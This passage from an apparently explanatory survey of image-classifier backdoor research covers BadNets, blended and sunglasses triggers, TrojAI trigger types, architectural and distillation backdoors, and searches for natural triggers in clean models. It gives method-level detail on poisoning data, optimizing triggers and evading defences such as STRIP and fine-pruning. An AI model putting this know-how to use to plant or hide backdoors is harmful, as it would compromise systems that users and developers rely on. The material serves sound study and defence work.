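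The sign backdoor reached the Swedish network because someone copied the layers that contained it, whereas universal perturbations transfer between networks that share no weights.

### Blended triggers and small numbers of images

A company that trains a network for a customer can poison as much of the data as it likes. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered a weaker attacker, who slips a few images into someone else's training set without knowing the rest of the data or the type of model. They attacked face recognition, using about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Trained on clean data, their model identified 97.83% of test faces correctly.

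Their blended trigger covers the whole picture, so the mask in the stamping formula is 1 everywhere and the formula becomes:

x̃ = α · p + (1 − α) · x

Any image can serve as the pattern p. Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. They used a small α in the training images, so that people would be less likely to notice the pattern, and a larger one in the attack, where a stronger pattern works better. In one test they added 115 faces blended with noise at α = 0.2 to the training data. The trained model then identified 53.74% of faces blended at 0.2 and 97.43% of faces blended at 0.5 as the target person, and its clean accuracy was 97.82%. The cartoon worked with a much fainter blend in the training data. With 115 training faces at α = 0.02, which changes no pixel by more than about five brightness levels, the ASR was 83.00% on faces blended at 0.2. A blend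 at 0.2 can change a pixel by as much as 51 levels, five times the limit in the 2016 experiments on universal perturbations.

The 115 poisoned images made up only about 0.02% of the 600,000 in the training set, but all of them were labeled with the same person's name. The average person had fewer than 500 images, so the poisoned ones would make up around a fifth of the images with that name. That share probably matters more than the 0.02%, because Chen and colleagues trained on an equal number of images per person in each pass through the data.

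Triggers that cover only part of the face needed fewer images. With 57 poisoned images, medium-sized purple sunglasses gave an ASR of around 90%. They also worked when they appeared only faintly in the training images, at α = 0.2. Black-framed glasses at α = 0.2 reached only 7.25% with 57 images, even in the largest size, possibly because they cover less of the area around the eyes. The attacker can therefore pick any pattern, but some patterns need about ten times as many poisoned images as others.

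Five images were enough to implant a backdoor when the trigger was one particular photograph. In all ten trials, the model always gave the wrong name to that photograph and to versions of it with slight random noise. Like an adversarial example made for one image, this backdoor is limited to one photograph and close variants of it, whereas the sunglasses are meant to work on any face.

For a physical test, Chen and colleagues photographed five people in real sunglasses and real reading glasses from several angles, and always tested on a person whose photographs were not in the training set. With the sunglasses, two of the five reached an ASR of 100% after 40 poisoned images, while the other three stayed below 100% even after 200. Reading glasses worked less well. Both pairs were ordinary glasses that anyone could wear, whereas the adversarial glasses in earlier research had to be made for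 each wearer. When the researchers tried a pair other than the trigger, the ASR was 0%.

One of their results suggests that a planted response can rely on features the model learned from clean data. They took VGG-Face, a face recognition network, kept its first 37 layers as trained on clean data, and trained only the last layer on the poisoned set. That layer can only reweight features that the earlier layers already compute. Eleven images were enough to plant the noise pattern with an ASR of 99.86%, while the cartoon took 1,154 images to reach 92.70%. Presumably the clean layers already responded to the noise in a distinctive way, and the attacker only had to link that response to the target label.

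### Choosing when the trigger acts

An implanter can also decide under what conditions the trigger works. TrojAI, which is run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, has produced 19,264 models for testing, about half of them with backdoors. The image classifiers in its early rounds learned from artificial scenes in which a traffic sign stands in front of a street photograph, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. The programme used these types of trigger:

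| Type | When it acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | On images of any class | A polygon sends every sign to one target class |
| Class-conditional | Only on a chosen source class | A polygon turns class 2 into class 3 and has no effect on other signs |
| Spatial | Only in a chosen place | The polygon works at the bottom left of the sign |
| Spectral | Only in a chosen colour | A red polygon works and other colours do not |
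| Whole-image filter | When a colour change covers the picture | A sepia tone |

A model would not learn from the poisoned images alone that a trigger should work only on certain classes. If every training image with a red polygon has the label "class 3", the simplest rule is that a red polygon means class 3, and the model may apply it to all signs. The TrojAI team therefore also put the polygon on signs of other classes and left their labels correct. The simple rule mislabels all of these images, so training pushes the model towards a rule that depends on both the polygon and the sign. The team often also added images with incorrect or non-working triggers, which can similarly teach the model to respond only to triggers of a certain colour or in a certain position.

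With three or more classes, a linear classifier could not learn such a rule reliably, because a lit pixel adds the same amount to a class's score in every image. A network with several layers can have a neuron that activates only when the trigger and a stop sign are both present. TrojAI put up to four triggers in one model, which could classify the same sign as class 3 with a red polygon and class 4 with a blue one.

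Someone optimizing a patch against a finished model can aim for similar conditions, for example by penalizing patches that affect the wrong classes. But it's possible that no patch meets them on that model, and this attacker can't retrain the model to respond to one. An attacker who implants a backdoor also isn't limited to fixed patterns. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes triggers that warp the image slightly and triggers that a second network generates for each input. Some attackers compute their triggers by adversarial optimization, or leave the labels of the poisoned images correct, but a backdoor requires neither.

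An attacker can also leave the target class open. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, planted a single backdoor that can make the model assign an image to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ("Universal" refers here to the target classes, not to the images.) Their trigger is a grid of 30 black or white squares that covers 3.8% of the picture, and the pattern of the squares encodes the class the attacker wants. To choose the patterns, they used a publicly available classifier to find 30 features that separate the classes well. Each square is black or white depending on whether the class is above or below average on one of these features. Related classes therefore get similar patterns, and learning one pattern helps the model learn the others.

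With 2,000 poisoned images (two per class, 0.16% of the data), the ASR averaged over all classes was 80.1% for the coded grids and 0.1% for grids with random colours. With 8,000 images, the random grids reached 100% and the coded grids 95.7%. Arbitrary patterns can therefore work, but patterns that follow the features of the classes can require much less poisoned data.

Gu and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from backdoors by intent. They regard adversarial examples as bugs in models trained without malicious intent, and they expect backdoors to remain possible even if someone fixes those bugs. Backdoors rely on what people normally train networks to do, which is to recognize a property of an image and treat images with that property differently.

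### Backdoors in weights and architecture

Poisoned data is the most studied way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker with the model file can also change the weights directly, as in the invented classifier. Abbasi and colleagues describe attackers who publish a backdoored encoder so that classifiers other people build on it inherit the backdoor. Other attackers flip bits in the memory of the machine that runs the model, and one such attack needs to flip only a single bit.

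Architectural backdoors use the design that Gu and colleagues had to set aside, in which an extra part of the network detects the trigger. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) explain in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* that this part's logic is built into the fixed connections between operations, not the learned weights, so retraining doesn't remove it. They cite an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of a network with an architectural backdoor and retrained it on clean ImageNet images. The backdoor still had an ASR of 96.2%, while the ASR of a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. The backdoor in the Swedish sign network, by contrast, lasted because the user had kept the convolutional layers. A model can therefore have a working backdoor even if all its weights were learned from clean data.

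Publicly shared models may already contain backdoors of this kind. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner has flagged suspicious branches in such models, but no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger these branches.

### What researchers test now

BadNets and blended triggers date from 2017 and are still the standard attacks. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers tested defences against these two attacks more than any others. The most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet. Most of the models were convolutional networks, and the review describes vision transformers as largely unexplored.

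Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared three convolutional networks with one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using five attacks and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The results leave little doubt that transformers can be backdoored. On CIFAR-100, one defence reduced the average ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. They take this as a sign that the defence was tuned to convolutional networks. These averages were measured after the defence was applied, so they don't show whether transformers learn triggers more or less easily than convolutional networks do.

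## Comparison experiments: when a backdoor's trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation

An attacker who can change both the model and the image can combine the two attacks. In the invented classifier, a faint pattern of 0.025 per pixel lowered the score by 2.5, and so did a corner weight of −5 with the corner pixel at half brightness. Combining a pattern of 0.0125 per pixel with a corner weight of −2.5 has the same effect, because each lowers the score by 1.25. If we give the same altered image to the classifier as it was before the edit, the score falls by only 1.25, so the tampering contributed the other 1.25.

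Researchers have built mixed attacks of this kind on deep networks. The same comparison with a clean model shows how much of their success comes from tampering with the model and how much from the trigger pattern.

### Changing the image and the weights together

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, wrote the attacker's task as one minimization over both the weights θ and the image x:

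min_θ E [ min_x ℓ(x, t; θ) ], with x within ε of x₀ and θ within δ of θ₀

Here ℓ is the loss for the target label t, x₀ is the original image and θ₀ are the clean weights. ε caps the change to the image, and δ caps how much the new weights may change the model's outputs on other images. E averages over the images the attacker wants mislabelled. If δ is 0, the attacker can't change the model, and the search on a single image produces an adversarial example. If ε is 0, the attacker can only retrain the model until it mislabels an unaltered image. A backdoor changes both the image and the model, with the same pattern and target label for every image.

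Pang and colleagues tested how far one change can replace the other by attacking 1,000 test images from each of four datasets. They gave each image a random target label and required the model to assign it with 90% confidence. They alternated between a PGD step on the image and retraining the model on the original data mixed with copies of the altered image. They then expressed each change as a fraction of what an attack using only that change would need.

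On traffic signs, the attacker could avoid more than 48% of the accuracy loss that retraining alone caused on other images by changing the image 5% as much as PGD alone needed to. On CIFAR-10, accepting 10% of the accuracy loss from retraining alone reduced the required change to the image by 37%. (The paper misstates which loss fell in this result, but the context makes it clear.) Retraining alone lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points on traffic signs and 0.12 on CIFAR-10. The attacker on CIFAR-10 can therefore make the perturbation more than a third smaller while lowering accuracy by about 0.01 points, too little for any user to notice.

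The two changes together also had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. On photographs of skin lesions, 20% of the image change alone gave an average confidence of about 0.25 in the target label, and 20% of the accuracy loss alone gave about 0.4. Together they gave more than 0.8.

In the invented classifier the contributions add up, so half of one always replaces half of the other. Pang and colleagues explain the more favourable trade-off in deep networks by the shape of the decision boundary. Retraining pushes a bulge out of the boundary until it includes the chosen image, and every other image inside the bulge changes label too. If the attacker first moves the image slightly towards the boundary, the bulge can be shorter. In a space of many dimensions, its volume shrinks much faster than its height. By their formula, making a shallow bulge in 50 dimensions 5% shorter removes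 about 73% of its volume. They proved that the volume always shrinks by a larger fraction than the height, assuming that the boundary starts out flat and the bulge is part of a sphere.

### A trigger optimized to excite chosen neurons

These experiments attacked one image at a time. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) had earlier combined an optimized pattern with retraining to make a reusable trigger. The attacker has a finished model but not its training data. The attacker picks an outline for the trigger, such as the Apple logo, and a neuron with strong connections to the layer before it. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels within the outline until that neuron is highly active.

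The attacker also creates substitute training images. For each person a face recognition model can identify, the attacker adjusts an average face until the model classifies it as that person. The attacker then retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron, using these images with and without the trigger. This strengthens the connection from the neuron to the target person's output and weakens other connections to compensate.

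With a trigger covering 7% of the picture, the retrained face recognition model identified 95.5% of the faces from its original dataset, and all the faces from another dataset, as the target. Its accuracy on ordinary faces fell by 2.6 percentage points. The choice of neuron made a large difference. In one comparison, the attack success rate on the original dataset was 91.6% with a well-connected neuron and 47.4% with a random one whose activation the optimizer had failed to increase.

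Liu and colleagues also optimized a trigger to directly increase the model's output for the target person, as an adversarial patch would. This trigger succeeded on only 18.7% of the faces from the original dataset, compared with 100% for a trigger aimed at an inner neuron. No layers follow the output, so the attacker had nothing to retrain. But the trigger was probably not the best possible patch, because their procedure optimizes a trigger on an otherwise blank image, whereas Brown and colleagues used many photographs.

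A test on a benign model supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues adapted an age recognition model to recognize gender by retraining its last two layers. The benign version classified 76.7% of normal images correctly and 74.8% of images with the trigger, even though they had optimized the trigger to excite a neuron that this version still contained. Exciting a neuron does little harm if the model hasn't been trained to link it to a wrong label. However, this test measured accuracy, not how often the model gave one particular label.

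In this attack, the trigger is finished before retraining begins. When Pang and colleagues instead alternated between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the model, the ASR on traffic signs rose by 39 points for a trigger of the same size and transparency.

### Perturbed training images with an ordinary trigger

An adversarial perturbation can also help implant a backdoor without being part of the trigger. Poisoned images usually have wrong labels, which a person checking the data could notice. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) looked for an attack in which every label is correct.

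Simply stamping the trigger on birds labelled "bird" hardly works. On CIFAR-10, even when they stamped 1,250 of the 5,000 training images in the target class, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. A model can recognize the birds without the trigger, so it has little reason to learn it. Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognize before stamping them:

x_adv = arg max L(x′, y, θ), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

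L is the loss of a separate, already trained model with weights θ, and y is the correct label. They solved this with PGD, as in an ordinary attack, but added the resulting image to the training set with its correct label. They limited the perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 300, or about five brightness levels per colour value. With only 75 such images, the ASR exceeded 50% for half of the classes, and test accuracy did not visibly change.

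The training loss supports their explanation. The model's loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so the model was recognizing these images mainly by the trigger. When they poisoned every image in the target class, the model could recognize that class only when the trigger was present.

Adding random noise instead of an adversarial perturbation helped the attack only when the amount of noise was small. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that heavy noise obscures the image so much that even a weak link between trigger and label reduces the training loss, but that this link is too weak to work on a clear photograph of a dog. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn a trigger response strong enough to override them. Blending images towards another class with a generative network also worked, though less well, so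 the attack doesn't require adversarial perturbations.

After training, the attacker no longer needs the perturbation and only stamps a small black-and-white pattern on an ordinary picture. The pattern works because the model learned to respond to it during training, so a paper's use of adversarial optimization does not prove that its trigger would fool a clean model.

### Universal perturbations as triggers

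In other attacks, the trigger is itself a universal perturbation. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) describes an earlier attack of this kind, called TUAP. The attacker computes a targeted universal perturbation on a substitute model, adds it to training images and changes their labels to the target class. On CIFAR-10, models trained on this data had an attack success rate of 96% to 100%.

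Lederer and colleagues tried this with correct labels, poisoning 1% of the data. The average ASR on CIFAR-10 was between 82% and 96%, depending on the network. On MNIST it was 78.7%, but for some pairs of digits it was only about 25%. They suspect that those digits were so easy to recognize that the model could classify them without relying on the trigger, the same problem Tsipras and colleagues had. They then adjusted each poisoned image so that training on it would move the weights in nearly the same direction as training on triggered images with the target label. This raised the MNIST average to 97.0%.

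Lederer and colleagues also compared an optimized patch with a plain colourful one of the same size, using the same poisoning method. The optimized patch raised the attack success rate from 57.4% to 95.9% on ResNet-18 and from 25.3% to 97.4% on VGG-11, but only from 15.0% to 41.7% on MobileNet-V2. They reported that the attack's success closely followed that of the universal perturbation itself, which worked poorly on MobileNet-V2.

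The gain has two possible explanations. A pattern that already pushes images towards the target class may be easier for the model to learn as a trigger, or the pattern may fool the model with or without poisoning. The ASR of the poisoned models doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the patch comparison includes no clean model.

### Applying the trigger to a clean model

The control experiment is to apply the trigger to a model of the same kind that nobody has tampered with. Shanmin Wang and Dongdong Zhao made this control central to *BackWeak*, where they call a trigger weak if a clean model satisfies:

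Pr[ k(G(x)) = t ] ≤ p₀ + εₜ

G(x) is the image with the trigger, k gives the model's label, and p₀ is the share of ordinary images that the clean model gives the target label t. The tolerance εₜ is at most 0.1. With ten equally common classes, p₀ is about 0.1, so a trigger can still count as weak if a clean model gives the target label to as many as 20% of all triggered images.

Wang and Zhao studied backdoors in knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The attacker publishes a tampered teacher, intending students to inherit the backdoor even though the developer uses only clean images. Ge and colleagues proposed such an attack, ADBA, in 2021. It optimizes the trigger while simulating the distillation. Wang and Zhao compared ADBA with their own attack, also called BackWeak, on CIFAR-10 and on 50 classes of ImageNet.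 In the table, "rise" is how much the trigger increased the share of images that the tampered teacher gave the target label, in percentage points. The other figures are percentages.

| Attack and dataset | ASR, clean teacher | ASR, tampered teacher | Rise, tampered teacher | Teacher's clean accuracy before and after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.41 | 97.64 | 71.30 | 90.63, 73.75 |
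| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 99.97 | 89.03 | 90.63, 87.97 |
| ADBA, ImageNet-50 | 1.18 | 90.09 | 17.63 | 74.09, 27.34 |
| BackWeak, ImageNet-50 | 5.76 | 99.92 | 94.81 | 74.09, 71.72 |

On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger had an ASR of 97.64% on the tampered teacher and 94.41% on the clean one. Tampering therefore added only about three points, and it lowered accuracy by 17 points. For one type of student, MobileNet-V2, the ASR was lower when the teacher had been tampered with (91.62%) than when it was clean (95.64%). BackWeak's trigger went from 4.89% on the clean teacher to 99.97% on the tampered one, so nearly all of its effect came from tampering.

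The ADBA result on ImageNet-50 shows why comparison with a clean model is not always enough. The trigger had almost no effect on the clean teacher, and the ASR on the tampered one was 90.09%, which suggests a real backdoor. But the trigger raised the share of images with the target label by only 17.63 points. The tampered teacher must therefore have given that label to roughly 70% of images without the trigger, which fits its accuracy of 27.34%. Separating the effects fully requires results for both models, with and without the trigger.

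Wang and Zhao wrote their own version of ADBA because its code was not public, and they restricted the strength of its trigger for the comparison. The accuracy losses may therefore be weak evidence about the original attack. The response of the clean CIFAR-10 models is harder to attribute to these changes, since the trigger scored about 95% on the teacher and on all three types of student distilled from it with the standard method.

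Wang and Zhao also tested a simplified version of SCAR, an attack meant to produce a teacher that ignores the trigger and students that respond to it. They first optimized a trigger to fool a clean teacher and a clean student, then trained a new teacher to label triggered images correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 32 brightness levels, the attack success rate (ASR) was only 1.51% on the tampered teacher but 84% to 88% on its students. On a clean teacher, the same trigger raised the share of images classified as the target label by 89.80 percentage points. Tampering had hidden an ordinary weakness in the teacher, which reappeared in the students. With a weak trigger instead, the students' ASR fell to about 2%.

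Weakening ADBA's trigger reduced its effect on the clean teacher from 85 points to zero, and the ASR on students distilled with the standard method fell from 91.62% to 6.71%. But a weaker trigger is also harder to learn, and the tampered teacher's own ASR dropped to 8.09%. The comparison would prove little without BackWeak, whose trigger still works even though it changes each pixel by at most eight levels.

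A plain white 5-by-5-pixel square gave even clearer evidence of a planted response. It raised the clean teacher's rate by only 0.59 points, but its ASR was 98.50% on the tampered teacher and between 75% and 91% on the students. This also suggests why an attacker with a clean model might tamper with it instead of computing a universal perturbation. Wang and Zhao argue that it is hard to make a perturbation that works on unknown students and survives printing and changes of lighting, while a backdoor can use any simple patch. They did not test physical triggers.

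### Mixed cases and missing reference models

Tampering with the model and the strength of the trigger pattern often both contribute to an attack's success. Wang and Zhao made three triggers for ImageNet-50 under increasingly loose limits on their effect on a clean model. The triggers raised the clean teacher's target-class rate by 6.72, 10.81 and 21.26 points, so only the first is weak under a tolerance of 0.1. On tampered teachers, all three had an ASR of at least 99.98%, which means tampering caused most of the effect in each case. The stronger patterns transferred better to students distilled with the standard method, where the ASRs were 42.80%, 69.04% and 88.77%. Because a trigger can exceed the tolerance and still belong to a working backdoor, the size of the difference between clean and tampered models is more informative than whether the trigger counts as weak.

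A low response on a clean model doesn't show that the attacker chose the pattern without optimizing it either. Wang and Zhao optimized BackWeak's main trigger towards the target class, but weakened it whenever its ASR on the clean teacher reached 5%. The result is a deliberately weak adversarial perturbation that passes the same clean-model test as the white square, which nobody optimized.

The main practical obstacle is getting a clean model. Wang and Zhao had the teacher model from before the tampering, but someone who downloads a model seldom has an untampered version. Anyone who trains a replacement needs clean data and should use the same architecture, because natural patterns also lose some of their effect on other networks.

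To make the comparison another way, Wang and Zhao tried to remove the backdoor with Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small clean dataset and then trains the suspect model to match the copy's internal responses. The ASR of BackWeak's trigger on the CIFAR-10 teacher fell from 99.97% to 5.76%, close to the 4.89% on the clean teacher. Accuracy also fell, from 87.97% to 70.67%, so the procedure removed much more than the backdoor. They concede that ADBA and SCAR may withstand such treatment better, which they attribute to triggers that can fool models without a backdoor.

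## Searches of normally trained models for triggers nobody planted

Wang and Zhao started with a trigger and checked whether a clean model responded to it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, instead searched for triggers in 56 clean models downloaded from the internet, 40 of which classify images. They suspected that an attacker may not need to poison anything, because ordinary training on clean data already produces models that respond to trigger-like patterns. They compare this to software, where programmers sometimes plant security holes but often leave them by mistake.

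### A definition based on effect

In their definition, a model f has a "backdoor vulnerability" if someone can find a transformation g of the input, the trigger, that meets three conditions:

E [ L(f(x), y) ] ≤ η

E [ L(f(g(x)), t) ] ≤ τ

E [ L(fʰ(g(x)), fʰ(x)) ] ≤ γ

L is the loss, y is the correct label of image x, t is the target class, and η, τ and γ are small thresholds. The function fʰ labels images as a person would. The first condition, functionality, requires the model to be accurate on ordinary images. The second requires that triggered images get the target label (exploitability) and that the same trigger works on most images, either from one source class or from all classes (trigger uniformity). The third, human perception stability, allows a visible trigger as long as people still recognize the original class.

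None of the conditions depends on how the model was trained, so a planted trigger and one that an attacker happens to find both qualify. Gu and colleagues, and Wang and Zhao, also require that a normally trained model not respond to the trigger, which excludes everything this search could find in such a model.

Nobody can write down fʰ as a formula, so in practice Tao and colleagues replace the third condition with a limit on size:

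Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

Here h converts an image into the form in which changes are measured, Φ measures how far the altered image is from the original in that form, and β is the largest difference allowed. For a patch, h leaves the image as it is and Φ counts the changed pixels. A colour filter changes every pixel, so for filters h is a neural network that extracts features such as colour and texture, and Φ compares those features.

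They acknowledge that natural backdoors resemble universal adversarial perturbations, but point out that the 2016 perturbations had no target class and had to be faint and stay within a per-pixel limit. A natural backdoor can also be a patch, a filter or a fixed rule that produces a different pattern for each image. The definition of a natural backdoor therefore covers more kinds of change, but a targeted universal perturbation like those of Huang and colleagues still satisfies it, as does the toaster patch on the models it fools reliably.

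### How the search works

Tao and colleagues randomly selected 20 ImageNet classifiers from the website of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, and 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers from two public code collections. The other 16 models were 14 text classifiers and two that analyse program code.

To decide what to look for, they used published backdoor attacks, 11 of them on images, as a guide. For each kind of planted trigger, they searched the clean models for an unplanted one of the same form. The method, called trigger inversion, uses optimization to find a pattern that sends many images to one class. For local changes such as patches, it uses the same stamping formula as a poisoner, but has to find the mask and the pattern that a poisoner simply chooses. For changes to the whole image, the search passes the image through an encoder, which turns it into features, then through one adjustable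 layer, then through a decoder, which turns the features back into an image. In both cases it minimizes:

E [ L(f(g(x)), t) + λ · k · ( Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) / β )ᵇ ]

The first term falls as the model becomes more confident in the target class. The second penalizes the trigger's size, with λ and k setting the penalty's weight. The ratio in brackets is 1 when the trigger is at the size limit, and because b is greater than 1, the penalty rises steeply above that limit. If b were 4, the penalty for a trigger twice the permitted size would be 16 times the penalty at the limit, and for a trigger half the permitted size it would be a sixteenth.

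The attacker needs the model's weights but few images. Tao and colleagues used 300 images for most searches on ImageNet models and 100 on CIFAR-10 models. They then measured the attack success rate on the whole test set or, for one-class triggers, on all test images of the source class. They accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind.

They first tried the method on models with known backdoors. The triggers it found mostly resembled the planted ones, but for two kinds of attack the triggers looked quite different and still had a very high attack success rate (ASR).

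### What they found in clean models

A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made a clean VGG16 model from the PyTorch website assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one target class. The patch covers about 0.9% of each 224 by 224 pixel image. Tao and colleagues compare it with a planted patch of about 48 by 48 pixels, or 4.6% of the image, in a poisoned ImageNet model. The clean model's patch stays in one position, while the toaster patch had to work anywhere in the picture.

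The paper lists the highest ASR found on each of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers for triggers that act on all classes. The table gives the average and range of these figures, in per cent, for eight kinds of trigger.

| Kind of trigger | Average ASR | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.31 | 75.89, 95.54 |
| Patch that changes with the image | 83.58 | 59.10, 97.96 |
| Half of another image | 99.95 | 99.86, 100.00 |
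| Slight warping | 31.50 | 18.90, 46.38 |
| Blended pattern | 86.39 | 61.34, 99.91 |
| Faint stripes | 68.65 | 39.32, 86.31 |
| Colour filter | 67.99 | 29.51, 94.41 |
| Sunrise style | 89.78 | 74.12, 98.08 |

The highest figure is the least informative, because a person may no longer see the original class when half the picture comes from another image. This trigger therefore arguably fails the perception condition. Tao and colleagues don't find the result surprising. The blended patterns were also allowed to make much larger changes than a faint universal perturbation, because the planted attack they had to match gives the pattern a share of up to 0.2.

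Warping is the exception, because the search found no strong natural counterpart to the planted backdoors that respond to it. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the very specific way warping twists lines. A warp that reliably changed how one of these models classified images would therefore be a reason to suspect tampering, unless a better search found natural warp triggers.

They also searched for a trigger unlike those in the 11 attacks. It makes a fixed change to the image's frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across the picture. On 20 models, these triggers had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 89.40%. The altered pictures look as if they had raindrops or water waves on them.

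Tao and colleagues counted 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in each of the 56 models. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65 in the same models. All of those were patches, so the new search found more at least partly because it covered more kinds of trigger. The total also depends on how many target classes and kinds of trigger they tried, so it is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the models have. The peer-reviewed version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), also gives a total of 315, but for 54 models, the number left without the two that analyse code.

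### Evidence on causes

Tao and colleagues regard the training data as the main cause. To test this, they took eight CIFAR-10 classifiers with different architectures, computed triggers that worked on three of them, and tried the triggers on the other five. Most had an attack success rate (ASR) above 70%. A filter-like trigger aimed at all classes did worse on three models, but still made them classify about half of the images as the target class, compared with 10% for random guessing.

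Architecture made some difference. Triggers computed on two models from one family, such as VGG, usually worked better on other members of that family than on models outside it. Training settings mattered less. The same triggers were also tested on ResNet-18 models retrained from scratch, each with one setting changed. Using fewer images per training step lowered the ASR by around 20 points, but it stayed at about 50% or higher. Most other changes had little effect.

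They suspect that the models all learn the same superficial patterns from the data, similar to what other researchers call non-robust features. The experiments fit this explanation but don't establish it. All eight classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, so a trigger that transfers among them could exploit something in the dataset or something that networks of this kind have in common. Testing the first possibility would require training the same architecture on different data. The perturbations that Huang and colleagues took from ImageNet classifiers are some evidence against a purely dataset-based explanation, since they also fooled CLIP encoders trained on other images.

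### Defences and retraining

Natural triggers survived several defences designed for planted ones. One defence, STRIP, overlays a suspicious image with many clean images and checks whether the predicted label stays the same, which would suggest that a trigger is overriding everything else. On 17 of 20 ImageNet models, STRIP let through at least 20% of the images with natural all-class patches. Tao and colleagues explain that a natural trigger uses features the model learned from ordinary images, so features in the overlaid images compete with it, whereas a planted patch is foreign to those images. If so, natural and planted triggers differ in detectable ways, but the researchers did not include planted triggers in the same test.

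Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, hardly helped either. However, Tao and colleagues searched for new triggers after the pruning. This is a harder test than defending against a planted backdoor, where the defence only has to stop one existing trigger from working.

Model hardening did help. It works like adversarial training but uses triggers. It repeatedly computes new triggers against the current model and trains the model to classify the triggered images correctly. The next table gives the results for a CIFAR-10 classifier, in per cent. The figures after clean accuracy are the ASRs of triggers found by a new search.

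| Model | Clean accuracy | Patch | Changing patch | Half of another image | Colour filter | Sunrise style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.07 | 94.99 | 75.36 | 100.00 | 47.56 | 89.87 |
| Hardened with patches | 91.04 | 26.93 | 11.48 | 100.00 | 35.93 | 73.28 |
| Hardened with feature changes | 92.02 | 82.12 | 52.86 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 35.83 |

Hardening with patches worked well against patches but not against changes of style, and the reverse was true of hardening with feature changes. Neither version affected the half-image trigger. Accuracy fell by 2.03 points in one case and 1.05 in the other, although Tao and colleagues describe the loss as less than 2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had much less success when they retrained VGG-F against universal perturbations, but their new patterns only had to change the label, not produce a chosen one. In 2024, Tao and colleagues wrote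 more cautiously that hardening might remove such backdoors "to some extent".

### Everyday objects as triggers

*Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) uses "natural" in a different sense, for real objects that could serve as triggers. Researchers who wanted to study physical backdoors had to take their own photographs of such objects, and one set of about 3,000 pictures in ten classes took months to put together. Large public datasets already contain many pictures with two or more objects, so Wenger and colleagues searched them for pictures in which one object could act as the trigger and another as the object to be misclassified.

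They represented each dataset as a graph, with a point for every kind of object and a link between any two that appear in the same pictures. The more pictures two objects share, the stronger the link. A good trigger has strong links to many other objects. Among the objects linked to a trigger, they picked a set that rarely appear together, since the model might otherwise associate one of them with the target label. They left out human features such as eyes and hands, which would activate the backdoor by accident too often.

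This method produced triggers such as jeans, chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet, and wheels, jeans and chairs in Open Images, another large public collection. An attacker can plant a backdoor triggered by jeans without editing any images, by giving the target label to pictures of skateboards, guitars and scarves that also contain jeans and leaving the labels of those without jeans unchanged.

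Wenger and colleagues trained ten-class models with 20% of the data poisoned in this way. In the Open Images tests, these models had an average ASR of 68% and a clean accuracy of 72%, compared with 0% and 79% for models trained without the false labels. The objects therefore pass the clean-model comparison, and the backdoors are planted even though the triggers occur naturally. An investigator who finds that a model responds to doormats can't rule out an attack just because doormats are ordinary things to find in photographs.

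Training data with correct labels can create a similar link. The TrojAI team gives the example of a model that learns to identify buildings from aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the model may treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it.

The team proposes to measure such a weakness by comparing error rates within one class:

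ACE = E [ M | Z = z, Y = y ] − E [ M | Z = z′, Y = y ]

M is 1 when the model makes a mistake and 0 when it doesn't, Y is the true class, and Z is a feature that can take the value z or z′, such as "field" or "no field". ACE stands for average causal effect. If the model misclassified 40% of bases with a field and 5% of bases without one, the effect would be 35 percentage points. Both groups contain only bases, so the difference can't come from a change in the true class. But the subtraction assumes that the feature is unrelated to the class and to other features, and a soccer field doesn't fit that assumption well, because its association with schools causes the problem.

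### Patches on clean and poisoned traffic-sign models

Teams in the TrojAI programme compete to tell poisoned models from clean ones, and a detector that finds a trigger-like pattern in a clean model could raise a false alarm. The programme's researchers therefore looked for natural triggers in work published in January 2026, optimizing patches against the models from Round 11, the last round with image classifiers.

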